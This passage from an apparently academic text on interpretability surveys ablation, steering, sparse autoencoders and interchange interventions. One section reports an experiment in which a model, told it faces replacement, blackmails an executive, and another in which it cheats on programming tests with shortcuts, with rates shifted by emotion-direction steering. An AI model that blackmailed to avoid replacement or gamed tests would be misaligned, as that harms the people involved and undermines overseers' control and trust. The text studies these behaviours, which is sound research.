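A structure may normally contribute to the output even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged, because other parts of the network may have compensated for its loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

A well-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each of its attention layers has several units called heads, which work in parallel. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They found a few heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they removed these heads, the model still favoured the right name almost as strongly, because other heads that had previously contributed little took over the copying. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later found that when they removed a whole attention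 layer from a larger model, a later layer often compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might be expected to encourage backups because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

In an invented example, component A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. Component B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2.7 points when A's contribution is missing. Removing A lowers the score from 3 to 2.7, so its effect looks negligible. Removing both lowers the score to 0. If the experimenter removes A but holds B's contribution at its usual value of 0, the score also falls to 0, which shows that A normally contributes all 3 points.

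The null result from removing A alone therefore shows that A was not necessary for the right answer, since the model would have found it anyway. But the result is misleading about how the network actually arrived at its output, which is what a theory of its representations has to explain, because A did produce the answer on this occasion. To show that A was idle, the experimenter would also have to remove the plausible backups, or hold later components at their original values. Holding them fixed can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

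A failed steering experiment is inconclusive too. The activation's projection onto the direction may already be so high that raising it further makes no difference, or the experimenter may have steered at a layer after the one where the network uses the direction.

### Mutual manipulability

Neuroscientists combine experiments in a similar way. To find out whether the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is involved in a rat's memory for places, they put the rat in a maze and record from its hippocampus. They also damage or stimulate the hippocampus and watch how the rat does in the maze. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver turned this practice into a criterion called *mutual manipulability*. A part belongs to the mechanism for some activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part.

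Craver needed both halves because many things can disrupt an activity without being part of it. Cutting off a rat's oxygen would ruin its performance in the maze, but that does not make the oxygen supply part of its spatial memory. Similarly, deleting a direction that a network uses for every text would damage its warnings about overdoses along with everything else. The input-side test helps exclude such a direction, because the direction's value will not change much when only the danger changes.

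Some philosophers have objected to the idea of changing a part by changing the whole activity. The activity consists of what the parts do, so a change in it already includes changes in them and doesn't seem to cause them. In 2021 Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered that a part belongs to a mechanism when it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. The experimenter intervenes on the input and detects a change in the part, then intervenes on the part and detects a change in the output. This version fits neural networks especially well because the order of computation determines what comes before what.

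But a part can pass this test without representing anything, as the wire in a doorbell does. To support the claim that a part represents something, the part's effects must also fit what it is said to represent.

### What an intervention leaves open

Joshi and colleagues examine what such experiments can establish, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three levels of causal question. Questions about association ask which things occur together, and researchers can answer them with a probe. Questions about intervention ask what happens, on average, when somebody changes something. Counterfactual questions are about one particular case, such as what change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a harmful prompt that it complied with. Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next.

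In their view, ablation and activation patching show only that an intervention changes some measure of behaviour on average over a set of prompts. The effects on single prompts can still vary widely. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests, and an ablation makes it comply with 20 of those 50 and refuse 20 that it had accepted. The refusal rate stays at 50%, although the ablation reversed 40 decisions.

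They also count necessity as a counterfactual claim, since it says that a particular output would have been different without the structure. On this view, ablation gives evidence about necessity but does not settle it. One might object that counterfactual claims are unusually easy to test in a neural network, because an experimenter can run exactly the same prompt again with the structure removed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. I think this objection is right for claims that mention only numbers, such as "the model would have refused if this projection had been zero", at least when the run can be repeated exactly.

 

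The result of an experiment can depend heavily on what the experimenter holds fixed, as self-repair shows. The interesting counterfactuals are also hard to test because they are about what the model represents, such as "the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful". To test this, a researcher must know which change in the activations amounts to a change in that content and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled examples in which the concept changes in a known way.

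They apply the same reasoning to steering. A direction that reliably makes a model more polite lets a user control politeness. But it may mix several concepts, be one of many directions that work equally well, or work by a route that the model does not normally use. The evidence that the model represents politeness with that direction would be stronger if the direction kept its effect on new kinds of text and its effects were specific to politeness.

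Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them to see how often researchers overstate their results. About half of the claims could be read as going beyond what the method supported. The count depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use in a weak sense, so it is better evidence of loose language than of false findings.

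### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on the same directions in a large commercial model. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers told it not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, speech and bodily sensations.

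The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activation vectors from the 50th token onwards. The vector for emotion $e$ is the average for its stories, $\bar h_e$, minus the average over all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$$

Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the subtraction should cancel most of what the topics contribute. To reduce the remaining confounds, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions of greatest variation that together accounted for half the variance, and projected these out of each emotion vector. This removes patterns that are common in neutral text, but not those for things like threats, which accompany fear in stories and rarely occur in neutral dialogue. The main findings held with or without this step.

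In one input-side test, a user tells the model how many milligrams of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, they have taken for back pain, and only the number changes between prompts. As the dose became dangerous, the projection onto "afraid" just before the model's reply rose and the projection onto "calm" fell.

In another version, the user says they feel great, have no more pain and would like more tablets. The researchers compared doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg. At the digit, the early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the projection onto the "terrified" direction was higher for the larger dose. Since the user had expressed only pleasure, the direction was evidently not responding to emotional words or to the user's stated mood. But a larger overdose is more dangerous as well as more frightening, so the test does not show whether the direction represents fear or danger.

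**Preferences among activities.** For the output side, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping somebody defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the activities in each pair, in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They used the answers to compute an Elo score for each activity, like the ratings given to chess players.

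Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the projections at the words naming the activity. The projection onto "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 and the projection onto "hostile" at −0.74, which showed an association but not yet a causal effect.

They then divided the activities into two groups of 32 and steered at the words for one group but not the other. Steering with "blissful" raised the average score of the steered activities by 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had been level with another would now beat it about 77% of the time after steering with "blissful" and 15% of the time after steering with "hostile".

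The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. For each one, they measured how its activity correlated with the model's preferences without any intervention, and how much steering with it shifted those preferences. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85. Vectors that were more active on activities the model already preferred also tended to make it prefer an activity more when used for steering. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if steering had merely disrupted the model.

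It is less clear that the result concerns 35 separate emotions. How strongly a vector correlated with preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was (the correlation between the two was 0.76), so a single scale from bad to good could produce much of the agreement. The steering strength that produced these shifts, 0.5, could also make the model misdescribe the activity. Asked to describe defrauding elderly people under "blissful" steering, it wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preference may therefore reflect a change in how the model interpreted the option.

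The correlations with preference were similar throughout the model, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The correlations alone would not have shown where the model uses the information.

The researchers also tested steering on blackmail and cheating. In the blackmail test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version is too likely to treat the scenario as a test. To test cheating, they gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task asked for a function that sums a list impossibly fast, and the model could cheat with a shortcut that worked only for the kind of list in the tests. The steering strength was 0.05, a tenth of the strength in the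 preference experiment.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time at a steering strength of −0.1 on "desperate" and about 70% of the time at +0.1. In a test of whether the model agrees too readily with users, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher.

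Whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant might explain the preferences, but it cannot explain the blackmail results, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. The effect of steering towards "angry" rose with strength and then fell, because at high strengths the model exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

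### The controls and the remaining doubts

The study has several useful controls. The researchers steered in both directions at a range of strengths, left half of the activities unsteered, and compared many emotions. When they asked the steered model "What just happened?", it did not describe events from the stories used to derive the vectors. They also derived a second set of vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, and these had little or no effect on blackmail.

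None of the main experiments ablates an emotion direction or steers with random directions of equal size. Without ablation, we don't know whether the model's usual 22% rate of blackmail depends on the "desperate" direction. The fall to 0% after negative steering suggests that it does, but the fall may come from pushing the projection below its normal range. The lack of random directions weakens the evidence from falls in the rate more than the evidence from rises. Blackmail takes planning, and almost any disturbance might interfere with planning, but it is hard to see why a random disturbance would more than triple the rate.

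Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did use random directions, in seven open models. Each model first wrote passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", without any steering. The researchers then had it process the same text again, steering it towards pleasant or unpleasant states only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model to choose a zone. The words were identical in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through the stored results of earlier processing, which attention draws on later. The models favoured the steered zone more when the steering had been more positive, and this effect was robust in five of the seven. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects. This supports a causal link between pleasantness and choice, though in other models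 and for only one dimension of emotion.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the phrase "functional emotions", which Sofroniew and colleagues use for behaviour influenced by the model's representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross argue that an emotion in people reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, and that Sofroniew and colleagues show nothing like that in the model. But they accept that the model has learned to represent emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

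Peiris (2026) makes a more direct challenge in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, arguing that the vectors may represent kinds of situation, such as having few options left, and line up with emotion words only because people describe such situations in emotional language. If so, steering with "desperate" works because it changes how the model represents its situation. She points out that this steering increased cheating even in transcripts with no visible sign of desperation, while steering away from "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts along with the cheating. This is some evidence against a simple picture in which desperation causes desperate behaviour, but it is not conclusive, because people can also act out of desperation without showing it.

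The way the researchers built the vectors partly answers Peiris. They used stories on the same topics for every emotion, so some tenants receive their eviction notice calmly and others desperately. The opening situation alone therefore can't explain the difference between the calm and desperate vectors. But the writer was free to add details, and a desperate tenant's story is likely to include an empty bank account that the calm tenant's story lacks. A stricter test of what the vectors respond to would hold those details fixed too, by comparing two characters who have both run out of options, only one of whom is at peace.

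## Structures that respond to one thing and cause another

A direction can pass an input-side test for one property and an output-side test for another. Suppose the projection onto a direction rises whenever a text mentions rain, but steering with it makes the model write about cancelled flights. This effect might be a sensible consequence of representing rain, or the direction might have little to do with rain in the model's ordinary processing. Neither test alone can distinguish these explanations. Sparse autoencoders are useful for studying such mismatches because they give each direction separate vectors for reading and writing.

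### Separate vectors for reading and writing

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $a$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of $h$ by adding up a few directions. Each entry of $a$ belongs to one sparse autoencoder feature. The feature's reading vector, a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, determines which activation vectors turn the feature on. Its writing vector, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is on.

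This arithmetic doesn't require the two vectors to match. A writing vector can lie exactly along the direction for some property even if the encoder never activates the feature when that property is present (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026).

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two connections separately for 6,800 features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They first multiplied each feature's writing vector by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation vector into a score for every token. The set $\ell$ of the 20 highest-scoring tokens serves as the feature's label.

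For the input score, they collected between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activated the feature and took the token in each at which it was most active. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that belong to the label:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They then took the label token that the model ranked highest as the next token, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and computed

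$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The vocabulary is so large that the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the gain in that token's probability.

Most features had a high input score or a high output score and almost zero on the other, and only a few scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Arad and colleagues call the two types *input features* and *output features*.

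One input feature in layer 8, labelled "primary" and its variants, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly on "She saw a", the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". That is a reasonable effect for a structure that represents the *current* word as "primary", but the output score doesn't capture it because it measures only the feature's effect on its own label. The hybrids behaved similarly. For example, amplifying one whose top label token was "contact" produced "lenses". A feature with a low output score may therefore still have effects, and those effects may fit what it responds to.

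The reverse holds for an output feature in layer 22 labeled "hair", which had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. The input score shows only that the word "hair" is not what activates the feature most. Some inputs must activate it, and they may be phrases that "hair" often follows. In that case, the feature represents what is likely to come next.

For steering, the output score is the more useful of the two. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, a language model rates steered answers on fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. Sparse autoencoder features originally scored 0.191 in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model and 0.140 in layer 31. Using only features with output scores of at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 and 0.470. Their own runs without this selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so much of the improvement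 over the original scores did not come from selection. Compared with those runs, selection raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31.

Choosing features by what activates them can also work for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, where users tag posts by topic. They labeled a feature "baseball", for example, if its activity reliably picked out the posts with that tag. Their method also discarded features with low output scores, but they were surprised to find that skipping this step made steering only modestly worse.

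The difference may depend on whether the label names a topic or a single word. A text about baseball usually stays about baseball, so a direction that responds to the topic can also promote it. The word "primary" is seldom followed by "primary", so a direction that responds to that word has to promote something else.

### Reading both connections from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive both connections from the model's weights, without running the model on any text. They compare a feature's reading vector with each input token's stored vector to see which tokens should activate the feature, and its writing vector with the vectors that score output tokens to see which tokens it should promote.

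In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the results differ between early and late layers much as Arad and colleagues found. Reading vectors often match a coherent group of words in the early layers, but almost never after the first third of the network. Writing vectors almost never match such a group at the start of the network, but more than half do in the last layer. In Gemma 2, the two comparisons give similar curves because the model uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them.

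Arad's input score may therefore not fully carry over to other models. The score compares the tokens that activate a feature with a label taken from the feature's *writing* vector. This can work in early layers of Gemma 2 because of the shared table. In Llama, an early feature might respond to one word with perfect reliability and still get a low input score, because its writing vector has no readable label.

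Liu and Deng also look for effects on attention. Each attention head computes a query and a key from the vector at every position, and moves more material from one position to another when the first position's key matches the second's query. When a feature is active, its writing vector changes the query and the key at its position. If $q_i$ is what feature $i$ contributes to a query and $k_j$ what feature $j$ contributes to a key, the match between them in a head of dimension $d$ is

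$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Liu and Deng convert these scores into shares of attention. They call a feature a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention would go to ten features. They call a feature a *key hub* if the ten features that attend to it most would give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

They tested these predictions by deleting features from real runs. They compared each deletion with that of a partner feature, which was active at the same position and had a writing vector of the same length. Deleting a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention more than deleting its partner in at least 93% of the pairs in every test. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 for query specialists and from 9 to 37 for key hubs.

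Such a feature may have no recognisable words associated with its input or output. It changes which position the next layer takes information from, so its effect on the output depends on what is at that position. Someone who looks only for words the feature promotes could easily conclude that it does nothing in particular.

The weights show only the most direct connections. By the middle of the network, an activation vector contains much more than a token's stored vector, so comparing a reading vector with stored vectors reveals little about what activates the feature there. The attention scores cover only the next layer. As Liu and Deng acknowledge, deleting a feature tests what it writes but not what it reads.

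### Effects that vary with the context

If a feature's effect depends on the context, one would like to know how much it varies. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, deleted the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. Each deletion gives a vector of changes, $\Delta^{(c)}$ for context $c$. After scaling these vectors to length one, $v^{(c)} = \Delta^{(c)}/\|\Delta^{(c)}\|$, they averaged the product over all pairs of different contexts:

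$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \neq c'} v^{(c)} \cdot v^{(c')}$$

A value near 1 means that deleting the feature always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions. A low value can mean that the effects fall into a few groups, vary within a small subspace, or have no simple pattern. Further tests distinguish these cases.

They applied this to features from one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model, using three types of sparse autoencoder. The features they call *value-like* help the model recall which country a city is in. *Pointer-like* features are active in tasks whose answer depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier run of random words and repeating the word that followed it.

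The model's performance clearly depends on the pointer-like features. In a task where the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, deleting nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Deleting nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Yet almost no single feature had an effect in a fixed direction. The four prompt-based tasks produced 239 selections, counting a feature once for each task in which it came up. Only three had effects in a single consistent direction, and three more had effects that varied within a small subspace. The effects of the rest were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns.

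A single fixed effect was also rare among the value-like features, found in only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data. But 14% to 36% of them showed some low-dimensional pattern, depending on the type of autoencoder.

Hoang and colleagues attribute the pointer-like results to the task, because copying "apple" requires raising a different token from copying "car". A feature could thus have a regular effect, such as promoting whichever word the context supplies, but look irregular when one compares its effects across tokens. The diffuse results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because a feature with no regular role would also produce them. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to predict the right token for each context and check whether deleting the feature lowers that token's score.

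### Harmfulness and refusal

Two directions can also look like representations of the same thing when researchers measure only one behaviour and both directions affect it in the same way. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and steering with a single direction can make them refuse harmless ones too. That direction may represent refusal rather than harmfulness, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the models they studied have a separate direction for each.

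One study examined activation vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows some formatting tokens. Harm and refusal usually go together, so the cases that could distinguish them were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the vectors for these exceptions were closer to those of other instructions that were equally harmful, while at the end of the prompt they were closer to those of instructions that got the same response.

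Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the first position, as the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. They took the refusal direction from the second position. In Llama 2 the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. But adding either one to harmless instructions made the models refuse, so counting refusals could not distinguish them.

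One experiment used a question for which judging a request harmful and producing words of refusal would lead to opposite answers. The prompt contained a request, such as how to make a cake, followed by a question about whether it could cause harm and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not.

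The first result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does not merely promote words of refusal, because that would have made "No" more likely, and "No" became less likely. The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement is weaker. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the model correctly calls a request harmful, but adding the refusal direction changes its answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction therefore evidently promotes "No" whatever the request. On the cake question, this effect could have hidden a change of judgement that favoured "Certainly". Asking the model to answer with neutral labels, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would remove the problem.

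A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the work, objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description. In their view, the direction elicits words that mean refusal, which vary with the context.

This suggests that the two directions have different contents. The first responds to harmful requests and changes both the model's refusals and its answers about harm, as one would expect if it represents harmfulness. The second correlates with the response the model is about to give and makes that response more likely. If it represents anything, its content is closer to an instruction to refuse than to a description of the request. Philosophers call the first kind of content *descriptive* and the second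 *directive*. Ruth Millikan holds that simple representations, such as the honeybee's dance, often have both. Zhao's experiments indicate that the two are at least partly separate in chat models.

### A readable direction that did not govern choice

The model's behaviour depended on the harmfulness direction. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a different case, in which a direction carries information about a property but does not reliably affect the choices it was supposed to explain.

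Behavioural economists have found that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still hold, than after a loss they have realised by selling. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled. They computed a direction from 756 pairs by averaging the difference between the activation vectors in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In another 756 pairs, the settled version had the larger projection onto this direction 91.1% of the time. In the 324 pairs that asked for a financial decision, the figure was 80.6%.

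They then used the direction to steer the model on the 648 prompts in those 324 pairs. The model had to name a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Positive strengths push towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open". The table gives the average change from the unsteered answers.

| Strength | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
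| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case, and the average wager rose whichever way Walsh and Barkett pushed. Pairs with a larger difference in projection did not show a larger difference in wagers (the correlation was 0.07). They think the most likely explanation is that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but does not connect to the process that produces the numbers.

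A control experiment makes that conclusion less secure. The model was asked directly whether each outcome was realised or on paper. Steering with a closely related direction raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8% at a strength of +100, and lowered it to 12.0% at −100. If the intervention barely changes the model's answers about the property, it is a poor test of whether the property influences wagers. The model also answered this question with only 52% accuracy without steering, and some prompts contained the instructions twice.

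Walsh and Barkett argue that steering that was too weak would still have moved wagers in opposite directions at opposite strengths. But noise could have hidden a reversal that small. They also steered only at the last position in one layer, so later layers could still get the original information from earlier positions. And if Gemma's wagers do not depend on whether an outcome is settled, no direction for that property could control them.

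Two other studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on the direction chosen. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. The direction that best separated the cases raised the measure of steering success only from 0.132 to 0.156, while a different direction in the same layer, the average of several probes, raised it to 0.530. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), by contrast, a readable direction for the language of a text reliably changed the models' output language. Removing it did not erase all the language information, which suggests it is only part of how the models represent language.

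### Detector, lever or half of a pathway

A structure may have a clear link to the input or to the output, but not both. It might be a *detector*, which responds to a property but is not used downstream. It might be a *lever*, which changes the output when an experimenter alters it, though the network does not normally use it for that purpose. Or it might be half of a longer pathway whose other half lies in a different layer, position or direction.

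If a structure is only a detector, changing it should make no difference to anything that depends on the property. One failed steering experiment is far too little evidence for this. The experimenter should try several tasks, including direct questions about the property, look for changes in later activations and attention as well as in the final words, and rule out backups. Walsh and Barkett's direction could be a detector, but their weak control leaves the question open. If a better intervention reliably changed the model's answers about whether an outcome was settled but did not change its wagers, the direction would be more than a detector, because it would represent the property for answering those questions, though not for wagering.

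To identify a lever, one has to change the input while preventing the structure from responding. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests and 85% of harmful ones, and steering with some direction produces refusals. The experimenter gives the model harmful requests while holding the projection onto that direction at its value on matched harmless ones. If the model still refuses 85% of the harmful requests, the direction is a lever, provided that no backup mechanism has taken over. If refusals fall to 5%, the model's normal response to harmful requests passes through the direction.

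The pathway reading concerns two structures, so the test has to involve both. Let $A$ be the upstream structure, $B$ the downstream one and $y(A, B)$ the resulting output, and write $B(a)$ for the value that $B$ takes when $A$ has the value $a$. Changing $A$ from $a$ to $a'$ has the total effect

$$y(a', B(a')) - y(a, B(a))$$

Holding $B$ at its original value leaves only the part that bypasses it:

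$$y(a', B(a)) - y(a, B(a))$$

If $A$ and $B$ are halves of one pathway, changing $A$ should change $B$, and changing $A$ should affect the output much less when $B$ is held fixed. For Zhao's directions, one would add the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction while holding the projection onto the refusal direction fixed at the end of the prompt. The extra refusals should largely disappear, but the model should still answer "Certainly" when asked about harm. Finding a mathematical function that links the two directions would not be enough, because a sufficiently flexible function can create a link that the network does not use.

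*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports related evidence from OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Reblitz-Richardson exchanged parts of the activation vectors between the requests in 42 matched pairs, starting with a single harm direction and then widening to a subspace for moral content in general. The wider exchanges influenced the model's moral judgements more, but they influenced refusal no more than the harm direction alone did. Information about harm therefore reaches the refusal decision in this model. However, about three quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on moral content more broadly, so the point where one half of a pathway ends and the other begins may have to be found separately for each model.

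## Testing both ends at once with interchange interventions

If an experimenter tests what a structure responds to separately from how it affects the output, the two results may concern different properties. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the structure's new value from a second, real input. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the *source*, and records the structure's value. She then runs it on another input, the *base*, replaces the structure's value with the recorded one, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Because the source determines the new value, the result depends on what the structure responds to as well as on how its value affects the output.

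On its blog, the Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone thinks the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. On the base input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum should be 4, and the output is 9. On the source input 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum should be 9, and the output is 15. Copying those neurons' values from the source run into the base run should then make the network output 9 + 5 = 14, which is not its answer to either input.

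To produce 14, the neurons must have picked up 4 + 5 from the source, and the later layers must have used their value as the sum of the first two numbers. If either connection were missing, the output would be different. A wrong output doesn't show which connection failed, so the separate tests are still useful.

Another advantage is that the network itself produces the swapped value, whereas steering can push a projection to a level that no input would cause. But the swapped value may never have occurred together with the rest of the base's activations.

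### The same-or-different network

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which we can follow every step of such a swap. It classifies whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Psychologists have long used this task to test whether animals and infants can recognise a relation between relations. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children succeed with some symbolic help, while pigeons have not been shown to succeed.

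The obvious algorithm for it is the logic circuit described earlier, with $B_1$ for the first pair, $B_2$ for the second, and $C = 1$ meaning "yes".

The network receives four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes

$$h = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)\big)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Write $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. Then $p$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The second layer and the output are

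$$g = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(q-p),\ p,\ q\big), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

In the base (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches. The first layer gives $h = (0, 0, 0, 1)$, the second gives $g = (0, 1, 0, 1)$, and the output is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, or "no". To test the hypothesis that $h_3$ and $h_4$ together have the causal role of $B_2$, we use the source (0, 1, 1, 1), in which only the second pair matches. Its first layer is (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying the last two values into the base's first layer changes that layer to (0, 0, 0, 0) and the output to 0, or "yes". The circuit gives the same result, because the base's first pair matches and the swap makes the second pair count as matching too. The network outputs "no" for each input on its own, so the swap cannot simply have carried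 over the source's answer.

The source (1, 0, 0, 1) differs from the base only in its first pair. Neither of its pairs matches, so the network's answer to it is "yes". Its last two hidden values are 0 and 1, the same as the base's, so swapping them into the base run leaves the output at 0.01. The circuit predicts this too, since $B_2$ concerns only the second pair. A structure that held the network's final answer would have failed this test, because swapping it would have changed the output from "no" to "yes".

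The source (1, 1, 1, 0) puts 1 and 0 where the base has 0 and 1. Both patterns mean that the second pair doesn't match, and the output stays at 0.01.

A structure can carry the right information and influence the output, yet still fail this test. The last value in the second layer, $g_4$, equals $q$, so a probe could always decode from it whether the second pair matches. But if we replace only $g_4$ in the base with its value from the source (0, 1, 1, 1), the second layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and the output rises to 1, which still means "no", while the circuit predicts "yes". The swap fails because $g_2$ still reflects the base's second pair.

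### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

A *high-level model* is a simple algorithm with named variables, such as the circuit with $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$. An *alignment map* says which part of the network corresponds to each variable and how to translate its values. Here $B_2$ corresponds to $h_3$ and $h_4$, and $C$ corresponds to the output:

$$\pi_{B_2}(h_3,h_4) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h_3 = h_4\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \pi_C(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \le 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

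The high-level model $\mathcal H$ is a *causal abstraction* of the network $\mathcal N$ if the two respond alike to matching interventions. Let $\tau$ translate the values of the whole network by means of the alignment map, and let $\omega(i)$ be the intervention on the algorithm that matches intervention $i$ on the network. Then the condition is

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

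for every intervention $i$ that the map covers. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

The condition applies only to values that some input produces, and the hand-built network shows why. No input makes $h_3$ and $h_4$ both equal to 1. If we force them to 1 on the base above, the translation rule counts the second pair as matching, so the circuit gives "yes", but the network outputs 0.02, or "no".

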